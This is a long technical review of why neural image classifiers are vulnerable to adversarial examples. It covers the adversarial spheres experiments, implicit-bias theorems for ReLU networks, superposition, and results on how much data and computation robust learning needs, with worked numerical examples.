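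The first ReLU network seems to have done somewhat worse. It made no errors on 10 million inner points, so its error rate there was very probably below 3 in 10 million. Errors that rare could be at least 0.22 away from inner points on average, but the attack found them at 0.18. The network's error rate explains most of its fragility, but perhaps not all.

Głuch and Urbanke tried to make an accurate classifier robust after training. Their method randomly divides the space into small cells and assigns each cell the classifier's most common answer for the data inside it. On the spheres, the size of perturbation that the resulting classifier provably withstands shrinks in proportion to the number of dimensions. They warn that the guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original classifier has a very low error rate, as the ReLU network does.

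The theorem does not limit the robustness of a model that makes no errors, such as the one-line rule. It explains why a few errors are enough to make a network fragile, but not why those errors remain after training.

### Data, architecture or objective?

A million training points were not enough for the quadratic network, but when Gilmer and colleagues trained it on new points throughout, as they had done with the ReLU network, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. This fits more general proofs that robust learning can need more data than accurate learning.

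But the ReLU network failed with the same supply of data, the same optimiser and the same loss, so the difference was in the architecture. The quadratic network squares and adds by design, which is almost the calculation the rule requires, whereas a ReLU network has to approximate length by combining responses to many directions.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, analyse how ReLU networks handle the length of an input vector. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants that units add to their sums), doubling its input doubles its output. Moving a point straight outward therefore never changes the sign of the output, so the network can classify only by direction, which carries no information about the label. In an earlier experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter had moved every training point straight across to the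 other sphere, and their network misclassified all of them. Bachmann and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks with a small bias at the output make the same errors when training data are scarce. A larger bias or more data fixed the problem.

They conclude that the failure is not evidence of a deeper fault in neural networks or the optimiser. But their remedy may not fix the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found, because searching for the worst nearby point is a much harder test than moving training points straight across. The ReLU network still failed that harder test after training on 50 million examples.

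Training also can't find a robust rule if the network is too small to represent one, though even a much smaller network can be very accurate. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units has to ignore at least half of the axes, so it can't represent the perfect rule. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network and estimated its error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

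Gilmer and colleagues started training a quadratic network from a perfect solution, with all 500 coefficients set correctly. At the start, the network gave inner points a 0.16% probability of being outer and outer points a 99.94% probability. These answers were right, but greater confidence would still lower the cross-entropy loss, so the gradients were not zero. As training went on, the average loss on test points fell while the worst-case loss rose steeply. After 1,000 steps, an attack could find adversarial examples.

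Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the objective, since a lower average loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. That explanation is partly right, but lowering the loss did not require giving up the perfect rule. Scaling up w and b by the same factor leaves every coefficient αᵢ unchanged and makes every correct answer more confident, so training could have brought the average loss arbitrarily close to zero while the network stayed perfect. The objective did not penalise the drift, and the optimiser's updates moved the network away from the robust rule.

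The amount of data probably also mattered. Gilmer and colleagues describe this run as a variation on their earlier setup, apparently the one with a million training points. With unlimited data, the same loss and optimiser had reached a perfect solution from an ordinary starting point. The closest equivalent experiment on photographs would start ordinary training from the weights of an adversarially trained network.

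The strict too-dumb account is true of the quadratic network trained on a million points, which could have represented a perfect rule but learned a fragile one. The fragile rule was so accurate that ordinary testing would never have revealed the difference.

### A method that needs much less data

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a different kind of learner, which uses the distances between points to find a robust rule for the spheres from a modest number of examples. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between two points depends almost entirely on how far each is from the centre. Two inner points are about √(1 + 1) = 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about √(1 + 1.69) = 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84.

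The method joins every pair of points that are closer than a chosen threshold, here 1.49. Nearly all the inner points are then joined to one another, while the outer points are left on their own. Next, it gives each point a value vᵢ so as to keep

Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all joined pairs,

as small as possible, without giving every point the same value. Joined points therefore get similar values. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which is why the method is called spectral. A new inner point joins the inner group and takes on its value, while a new outer point does not. An ordinary linear classifier can then learn which value goes with which label.

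Garg and colleagues prove that this rule gives the right answer for all but a tiny share of points, even when an attacker moves the new point by up to 0.0375. That share shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The same geometry implies that in 500 dimensions, a random inner point is within the threshold of more than 99% of the inner training points, while a random outer point is within the threshold of about one in 40,000 of them.

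This shows that classifying the spheres does not inherently require millions of examples, but it is weaker evidence that the method is more robust than a neural network. The guarantee only covers attacks up to size 0.0375, which is a quarter of what the ideal rule withstands and about a fifth of the distance at which the attack found errors in the ReLU network. That network might also withstand most attacks of this size.

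The method also has an advantage, because the researchers knew the two radii when they chose its threshold. Other learners that rely on distance do badly. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, mislabels points on the outer sphere because they are closer to inner points than to one another. As with the quadratic network, success seems to depend on how well the learner's built-in assumptions fit the task.

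### How much of this applies to photographs?

With the spheres, length alone determines the label, so a fragile pattern can't make a rule more accurate than the robust one, whereas in photographs it might. The spheres show that training can miss a robust rule, but not that this is why image classifiers are fragile.

The theorem also assumes that data is spread evenly in every direction, and photographs are not. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, judges that the sphere's geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice, partly because real images may lie near a lower-dimensional surface. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere in which each of two classes is concentrated in a small region, and a flat boundary between the regions is quite robust.

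Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a similar limit applies to MNIST's handwritten digits. They imagined a classifier whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The region beyond the boundary contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to that region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. A model with about the same error rate could therefore, in principle, have errors five times farther away. Nobody has built such a classifier, so this doesn't show that training could find one.

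The same test shows that the distance to the nearest error depends heavily on where the errors are. When the researchers cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary, only 0.01% of images were errors, but the average distance to an error was just 0.084, which fits Goh's analysis of linear features. On an evenly spread sphere, the data vary equally in every direction, so the direction of the cut makes no difference.

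The spectral method has had only a limited test on real images. Garg and colleagues applied it to 11,000 MNIST digits and found that, at large perturbations, one version did better than a small adversarially trained network. But they designed the attacks to fool that network and then reused them on the spectral classifier, because attacking it directly would have taken too much computation. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the spectral classifier's accuracy, and that a convolutional network with adversarial training might beat it. Even the basic method takes a lot of computation, because it compares every pair of images.

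They also asked whether the geometry of a dataset predicts how robust a network trained on it can be. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they calculated a bound from the graph of distances and adversarially trained a small network to tell the two digits apart. With one outlier left out, the correlation between the bound and the network's error rate under attack was 0.52. The geometry of the data therefore seems to account for some of the difference in robustness between these tasks, but much remains unexplained.

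## Does gradient descent itself prefer fragile solutions?

Several theorems show that, on some artificial tasks, gradient descent leads simple networks to a fragile rule even though the same architecture could implement a robust rule that is just as accurate. These theorems are the most precise version of the too-dumb account. But the same algorithm can find a nearly optimal robust rule with a different activation function or more detailed labels, so the preference for fragile rules doesn't come from the algorithm alone.

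### Many networks fit the data, but training finds only some of them

A large network can usually fit its training data with many settings of its weights. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these settings rather than others, even though the loss function doesn't favor them. Researchers have mostly studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new data.

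The best-known result is about homogeneous networks. Let Φ(θ; x) be the output for an input x, with a positive output meaning class +1 and a negative one class −1. The network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α:

Φ(αθ; x) = α^L · Φ(θ; x)

In a two-layer ReLU network with no bias in the output layer, doubling every weight and bias quadruples the output, so L = 2. Multiplying all the weights and biases by the same positive number never changes a predicted label, so the labels depend only on their proportions to one another, which is the direction of θ.

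Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved where that direction ends up. They considered gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and either the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) or the similar exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough that every training example has the correct label, the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a candidate solution to this problem:

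minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This is equivalent to fixing the size of the weights and maximizing the margin, which is the smallest output on the correct side across all examples. The candidates are KKT points, which meet the standard first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be minima.

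Maximising the margin makes a linear classifier more robust. The distance from x to the boundary of the classifier w·x is |w·x|/‖w‖, so smaller weights with the same outputs put the boundary farther away. In a network with hidden units, smaller weights can instead bring the boundary closer.

### A larger margin can mean a closer boundary

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. The training set has 10,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, and each input has one coordinate equal to 100 and zeros everywhere else. Half the inputs are positive and half are negative.

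One network has a hidden unit for each example, with a weight of 0.02 on that example's coordinate and a bias of −1. On its own example, the unit receives 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1. On every other example it receives −1, so the unit outputs zero. An attacker has to change an input by at least 50 to flip the label the network gives it.

If we halve the weights to 0.01 and remove the biases, every training example still gets an output of 1 on the correct side, but the squares of all the weights and biases add up to 10,001 instead of 20,004. This second network therefore has the larger margin, but it is much easier to fool. Without the biases, the units for other examples are exactly at the threshold of switching on. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples makes each negative unit output 0.0004. Together they output 2, which turns a positive example's +1 into −1.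 The length of this change is only 2.8.

Vardi and colleagues prove that training has the same problem under certain conditions. Their m training inputs are nearly orthogonal and all have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples. For such data, a two-layer ReLU network with at least m hidden units can withstand input changes of size proportional to √d. But at every KKT point, for a network of any width, a change of size proportional to √(d/m) flips the network's classification of every training example.

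The proof relies on a formula for the weights of a hidden unit j at a KKT point:

wⱼ = vⱼ · Σ λᵢ · yᵢ · sᵢⱼ · xᵢ

Here vⱼ is the unit's output weight, sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i switches the unit on and 0 if it does not, and the λᵢ are zero or positive. (On the threshold, sᵢⱼ can take any value from 0 to 1.) A unit that pushes the output up therefore adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones, and a unit that pushes it down does the opposite. The attacker uses one vector for all the examples,

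z = η · Σ yᵢ · xᵢ

where η sets its size. Subtracting z from a positive example cannot strengthen any unit that pushes the output up, and it gradually switches on the units that push it down.

This vector depends only on the training data, so it fools every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could produce from that data. It closely resembles the weighted sum of training images that Kumano and colleagues derived for their perturbations. Here, the vector transfers between networks because of both the data and the training method, even though a robust network exists.

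The theorem covers only training sets with fewer examples than dimensions, and only attacks on the training examples. Vardi and colleagues therefore also ran experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, or about 32,000 in 1,000 dimensions. One small vector still flipped the network's classification of every example at or near the minimum margin, and these examples made up at least 92% of each training set. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

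The labels in these experiments were random, so the data contained no pattern that could predict the label of a new input. The networks became fragile anyway, which the too-smart account can't explain.

### Merging clusters makes a network easier to fool

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to data that a network can learn from. The inputs fall into k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The inputs scatter around them with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. k can't be too large relative to d, and the training set needs at least k · ln²(d) examples.

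Under these assumptions, every KKT point classifies new inputs accurately. A robust network with one hidden unit per cluster also exists, and flipping its answer takes a change of more than √d/8. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, an attacker can flip a trained network's answer on almost any new input with a change proportional to √(d/k). With many clusters, this is much smaller than √d. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier is more robust than the trained network, although nearest neighbours did badly on the spheres.

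A numerical example shows why. There are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 for each class, and their centres are perpendicular vectors of length 100. A network can use either one hidden unit per class, whose weights are the sum of that class's centres divided by 10,000, or one hidden unit per cluster, with the weights and bias of the robust network above. An attacker starts at a positive centre, subtracts 1% of every positive centre, and adds 1% of every negative one. These 100 changes are perpendicular and each has length 1, so the total change has length 10.

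| | One unit per class | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Output at a positive centre | 1 | 1 |
| Output after the attack | 0 | 0.98 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 2.01 | 200.04 |
| Change needed to flip the label | just over 10 | at least 50 |

In the first network, the attack makes 50 reductions to the positive unit that together lower it from 1 to 0.5, and it raises the negative unit by the same amount. In the second, only the unit for the attacked cluster is on, and the attack barely changes its input. But the first network needs much smaller weights to produce the same outputs, so margin maximisation favours it.

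*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent merges the clusters in this way, as *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) had conjectured. The proof assumes exactly orthogonal centres, a fixed output layer and very small initial weights. After a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive unit are close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive centres, and likewise for the negative units. The network then classifies new data almost perfectly, but its accuracy falls to nearly zero under attacks of size proportional to √(d/k).

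The proof requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. If the unstated constant were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. Li and colleagues say their conditions may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the network merged the clusters as predicted.

The strict too-dumb account is true in this setting, because the network could have implemented a robust rule without losing accuracy. But the merged direction also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature, since it predicts the label of new inputs and a small attack reverses it. Attacks on it transfer, and a second network could probably learn about the real classes from the perturbations, which are made from the cluster centres. The experiments usually cited for the too-smart account could therefore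 succeed on data where a better learner would not need the fragile feature.

### The same algorithm can find a robust rule

Li and colleagues next labelled each training input with its cluster rather than its class, trained the network to tell all k clusters apart, and combined its answers into the original two classes. They prove that each hidden unit then lines up with a single cluster, and that the classifier withstands attacks of size proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

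The detailed labels did not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues constructed another network that gives nearly every input its correct cluster label but is fragile, because each unit mixes its own cluster with the others in its class. Gradient descent found the robust network instead. Its implicit bias therefore helped when the labels were detailed, but did harm when they were coarse.

To test this on real images, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on ten labels gave the correct group more often. They found the same on MNIST, where the two groups were odd and even digits. These results fit the theory, but more detailed labels could help for other reasons too. Training on ten labels is also far from enough to make a network robust. Ordinary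 CIFAR-10 networks already do this, and the one that Ilyas and colleagues tested had zero accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

Changing the hidden units can also reverse the result, even with the same labels. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) again uses clusters with perpendicular centres, now of length 1. (A GMM, or Gaussian mixture model, is a set of bell-shaped clusters.) No classifier can withstand attacks of size √2/2, about 0.71, because that is half the distance between two centres. The most accurate classifier, which essentially picks the nearest centre, comes very close to this limit when the dimension is high or the clusters are tight, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict.

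Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU", whose output for an input x is

max(w·x, 0)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For any p and an input x of length 1, the output is the ReLU's output multiplied by cos(θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between w and x. A larger p therefore weakens a unit's response to inputs that are only roughly aligned with w.

Suppose there are 50 positive clusters and a unit's weights have length 1. If the unit points at one centre, it responds to that cluster with 1 and to the others with 0. If it points at the average of all 50 centres, its cosine with each is 1/√50, or about 0.14. With an ordinary ReLU, its responses then add up to 7.1, compared with 1 for pointing at one centre. With p = 3, each response is cubed, which reduces it to 0.0028 and the total to 0.14, while the total for pointing at one centre is still 1. The two totals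 are equal at p = 2. When training starts from very small weights, each unit first turns towards directions that give a large total response, so this comparison suggests why p has to be greater than 2.

Min and Vidal prove that with p greater than 2, gradient flow reaches a nearly optimal robust classifier without any adversarial examples in training. Their proof also assumes small initial weights, tight clusters, equal numbers of examples per cluster and a squared-error loss, but the activation function is the assumption that changes the answer. In their experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, while a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh activation and a linear classifier were all fragile.

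So for these clusters, the fragility comes from how gradient descent interacts with the ReLU. Min and Vidal chose an activation that suits perpendicular clusters, much as the quadratic network suited the spheres, and their theorem does not cover photographs.

### Even a good bias can act slowly

Theorems about gradient flow usually describe where training would end up after an unlimited time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, ask how long ordinary gradient descent takes when its implicit bias does lead to a robust solution. They use about the smallest possible example, with a single input number x and two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The network has two ReLU units:

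Φ(θ; x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0)

The most robust boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient flow approaches it once both points have the correct label. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a fixed step size approaches it too, but for almost all starting weights the remaining error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Late in training, the boundary is at

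x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln(t), because each step is proportional to the remaining loss, which shrinks as the weights grow.

With a standard random start, the biases are zero and the boundary begins at x = 0. If the two weights differ in size, early training moves the boundary away, and it then returns very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues trained from 10,000 random starts, and 2,368 of the runs reached a low loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator was 1 or more, so getting the boundary to within 0.01 of the best position would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

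With a numerator of 1 and the step size they used, the boundary would be about 0.08 from the middle after a million steps, so the network would still have 92% of the best possible distance. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they prove the slow rate only for the two-unit network. In their example, slow convergence explains only a small loss of robustness, whereas merging clusters can reduce robustness by a factor that grows with the number of clusters.

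### Easy patterns can crowd out others

A network that merges clusters still uses all of them. Training can also produce a network that relies on one pattern and largely ignores another that predicts the label equally well. Simplicity bias is the tendency to rely on the simplest pattern that fits, and Li and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues (2020) that links it to fragility. One way a network can come to ignore a pattern is gradient starvation, in which an easier pattern makes the loss so small that the gradient is too weak for the network to learn much else.

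Suppose two features always match the label, but one has a strength of 3 and the other 1. A linear model that starts from zero gives each feature a weight in proportion to its strength, so the strong feature contributes nine times as much to the output. Now suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, as in a network with a hidden layer, and every weight starts at 0.01. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other weight on its path, so an early lead compounds. By the time the strong feature contributes 5 to the output, the weak one contributes about 0.0026, or 2,000 times less. The network now gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the gradient relative to the weights is about 1/75 of its initial size, so the weak feature has little chance to catch up.

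This may partly explain why Hermann and colleagues found little bias towards easy features in linear models but a clear bias after adding a single hidden layer.

Simplicity bias causes fragility only when the easy pattern is also easy to disturb, which depends on how the size of the attack is measured. In the earlier example of a thousand weak clues, each clue averages 0.095, so together they act like one feature with a strength of 0.095 × √1000 = 3, while the sturdy number has a strength of 1. Training therefore learns the clues first, and a small shift to every number reverses them. But if the attacker's budget limits the ℓ2 norm, cancelling the clues takes a change of length 3 and cancelling the sturdy number takes a change of length 1, so the preference for the easy pattern makes the network harder to fool.

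### Networks are fragile before training begins

Bubeck and colleagues proved in 2021 that two-layer ReLU networks with random weights already have small adversarial perturbations for any fixed input. Daniely and Shacham had shown this a year earlier for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to many deeper ReLU networks.

A rough calculation shows why. In a random two-layer network with a common choice of scale, an input of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions typically produces an output of size about 0.7. The gradient of the output with respect to the input typically has about the same length. If the gradient stays about the same nearby, changing the input by a length of 1 in the right direction, which is 1% of the input's length, is enough to flip the sign of the output.

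Networks are therefore already fragile before training, so fragility can arise without gradient descent or any data. This is a problem for any explanation that depends entirely on predictive patterns. But an untrained network's answers are meaningless, so a flipped answer is not a mistake in the usual sense. Vardi and colleagues also point out that properties of random networks may not hold after training. Training could in principle remove the initial fragility, and the random-network theorems don't show whether it does.

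Randomness left over from initialization can't explain the theorems about trained networks either, because the fragility they describe comes from the solution that training reaches. Li and colleagues start with weights so close to zero that the initial network contributes almost nothing to the final one. The results of Vardi and colleagues hold for any starting weights, as long as the trained network fits the data.

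That still leaves open whether gradient descent prefers fragile solutions or whether most solutions that fit the data are fragile. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study the same question for accuracy on new data. They compare gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the training data. The task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, using a model that multiplies together one weight matrix per layer and often serves researchers as a simplified neural network. For certain activation functions, they prove that guess and check does no better than chance as the network becomes very wide. For networks without an activation function, they prove that it becomes perfect as the network becomes very deep. Gradient descent did well in both cases in their experiments. If robustness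 behaves similarly, whether gradient descent causes the fragility could differ between wide networks and deep ones.

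## Could the cause be limited capacity, limited data or a hard computation?

A network can be fragile because it has too little capacity to keep its features apart, too few examples to learn a robust rule, or too little computing time to find one, although the clearest demonstrations come from artificial tasks. These explanations don't neatly fit either the "too smart" or the "too dumb" account, because a learner with such limits may be doing as well as any learner could. A related explanation is input size, because an image with more pixels lets an attacker combine more small changes.

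### Packing many features into a small layer

A layer that outputs n numbers has room for only n perpendicular directions. If every feature has its own direction, the next layer can read each one without disturbance from the rest. Superposition lets a network store more than n features, in directions that overlap. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ. The reading for feature j is then

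vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum on the right is interference from the other features.

Suppose a layer with two outputs stores five features in directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours have false readings of 0.31 and the other two have −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU sets all four to zero, so the layer works when only one feature is present. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, its reading is 0.62, which leaves 0.31 after the bias.

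With more features, an attacker can do this through much smaller changes. When 100 directions are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.2. An attacker can leave the target feature alone and move each of the other 99 by 0.1, up or down, so that every overlap pushes the target's reading the same way. The reading then shifts by about 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2. The whole change has a length of about 1, and a change of that length to the target feature alone would have shifted the reading by only 1.

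Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that adversarial examples exploit this interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because there are no labels, the attacks are designed to maximize the reconstruction error, using a change 10% as long as the average input.

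Researchers controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When features rarely occur together, overlap between them does little harm on ordinary data, so training packs in more features. Across 30 networks, superposition and vulnerability to attack both rose with sparsity. For one type of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability in such models rose more than threefold.

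Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability directly. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs switch on fewer units for an attacker to exploit. They also kept the sparsity the same and changed robustness through adversarial training, which lowered both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

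The amount of superposition alone doesn't determine robustness. Vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs along the same line, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Is superposition the cause in real networks?

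Nobody can directly measure superposition in a real image classifier, because nobody has a full list of its features. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders on ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets. For any fixed number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the layers of more robust networks more accurately.

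They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation, but the too-smart account suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile patterns, the network has fewer features left to store, and its layers become easier to rebuild. Superposition would then fall as a result of robustness, without having caused the original fragility. The review also warns that untested confounds limit what this measure can show about feature count and interference.

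Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't control superposition directly in real models, which is the main gap in their evidence. They can make a ResNet-18 more robust and see whether superposition appears to fall, but they can't test whether reducing superposition makes the model more robust.

Adversarial examples also activated more of the autoencoders' features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 active features to 351. The one-step attack raised it only to 128, so the result depends heavily on the attack. The autoencoders had learned from ordinary images, so they might need more features to describe any unfamiliar input.

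*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives stronger evidence that compression alone can cause fragility. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues used an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute the correct class after each attack and discard the attack if that class had changed. Their linear network compresses the evidence for k classes into m numbers. When m equaled k, 1,000 attack attempts at each maximum perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. When they kept m fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

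They also derived the best attack. If W is the matrix that produces the squeezed layer, and w_s and w_t are the directions for the current class and the target class, the input should change in proportion to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The changes that PGD found were nearly parallel to this, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. But the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and PGD would follow that gradient with or without superposition, so the agreement is weak evidence that superposition is responsible.

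The results on transfer bear more directly on the too-smart account. When the inputs varied independently, each training run arranged the class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred to another run. When evidence for certain classes tended to occur together in the data, separate runs arranged the directions almost identically, and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because the data lead networks to store features in similar ways, even if no individual feature is fragile.

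Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer that classified images. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two outputs and 0.16 when it had ten. But attacks still succeeded with ten outputs for ten classes, where the class directions barely overlapped. Interference between those directions can't be the main reason these attacks work, though superposition in earlier layers might be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

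If a network has no dimensions to spare, it can't store all its useful features without some overlapping, so it can become more robust only by losing accuracy, much as in the too-smart account. But here the fragility comes from how the network stores a feature, and the same feature could be robust in a wider network. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes theoretical results that also tie robustness to capacity. In these results, a model needs more parameters if its output must change more slowly as its input changes.

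Some networks use less capacity than they have. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 outputs in the final layer, using increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This result is closer to the too-dumb account, although the penalty is part of the training objective. The correlation also describes only the form of the attacks, not how easily they succeed.

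### Robust rules can need more examples

A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training images and still be fragile on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, report that an adversarially trained network could fit the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack. It classified about 87% of them correctly without an attack, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness.

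They explain how this can happen with two bell-shaped clouds of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y · θ + σ · z

where θ is a fixed list of d numbers with length √d, z is standard random noise and σ sets the amount of noise. The learner doesn't know θ. If σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner uses y · x from that example as the weights of a linear classifier.

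For instance, let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 5. Each weight learned from one example is mostly noise, with a signal of size 1 and an error of about 5. But the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms. For a new positive input, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

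An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so moving every input value by 0.25 against its weight lowers the total by about 10,200 and makes the classifier wrong about half the time. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the same attack would lower the total only from 10,000 to 7,500, with a standard deviation of 500. Averaging more examples brings the weights closer to θ. Three examples are enough here to get the error under attack below 1%, but the number needed grows with the dimension.

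Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for budgets ε between about d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging some constant times ε²√d examples gives 99% robust accuracy. They also prove that, at the highest noise level they consider, no learning algorithm can do much better than chance with fewer than about ε²√d / ln(d) examples.

The second proof constructs an attack that makes the two classes look the same to any learner with the same training data. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a list of numbers, θ̂. Given only those examples, new positive inputs form a cloud around θ̂ and new negative ones form an identical cloud around −θ̂. With few examples, every entry of θ̂ is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract θ̂ from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, which gives both clouds the same centre. The attack depends only on the training data, so it works against every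 learner that uses them, whatever its architecture.

If real images are like this, the strict too-dumb account is wrong about networks trained on small datasets, since no better algorithm could find the robust rule from the same examples. The too-smart account doesn't fit well either, because with unlimited data the learner in the example would find θ, which gives a rule that is robust as well as the most accurate.

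In a second model, based on black and white pixels, the right architecture can remove the need for extra data. Each pixel is +1 or −1 and is only slightly more likely to take the value typical of its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every pixel to +1 or −1 cancels any change smaller than 1, and can learn from a single example.

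MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues gave networks a fixed first layer that roughly converts each image to pure black and white. The networks then needed far fewer examples to become robust, and even with ordinary training they came close to the best published robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The original architecture could have learned the same layer, so ordinary training seems to have missed an available robust rule in this case. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

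Larger datasets raise robust accuracy. In Schmidt and colleagues' tests on house numbers, which used a dataset of more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

### When the robust rule is too hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubt that data is the main obstacle. They prove that if a finite list of candidate rules includes a robust one, the number of examples a learner needs to find a robust rule grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among 2^d candidates takes about d examples. A similar bound holds if a neural network can generate realistic images of each class, but the number of examples then grows with the number of weights in that network, which could be very large for photographs.

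But trying every candidate could take impossibly long. Bubeck and colleagues construct a task that takes impossibly long for any statistical query algorithm, a broad class of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data. Such an algorithm picks a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average to within a small error. SGD belongs to this class because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples. Most other common learning methods belong to it too.

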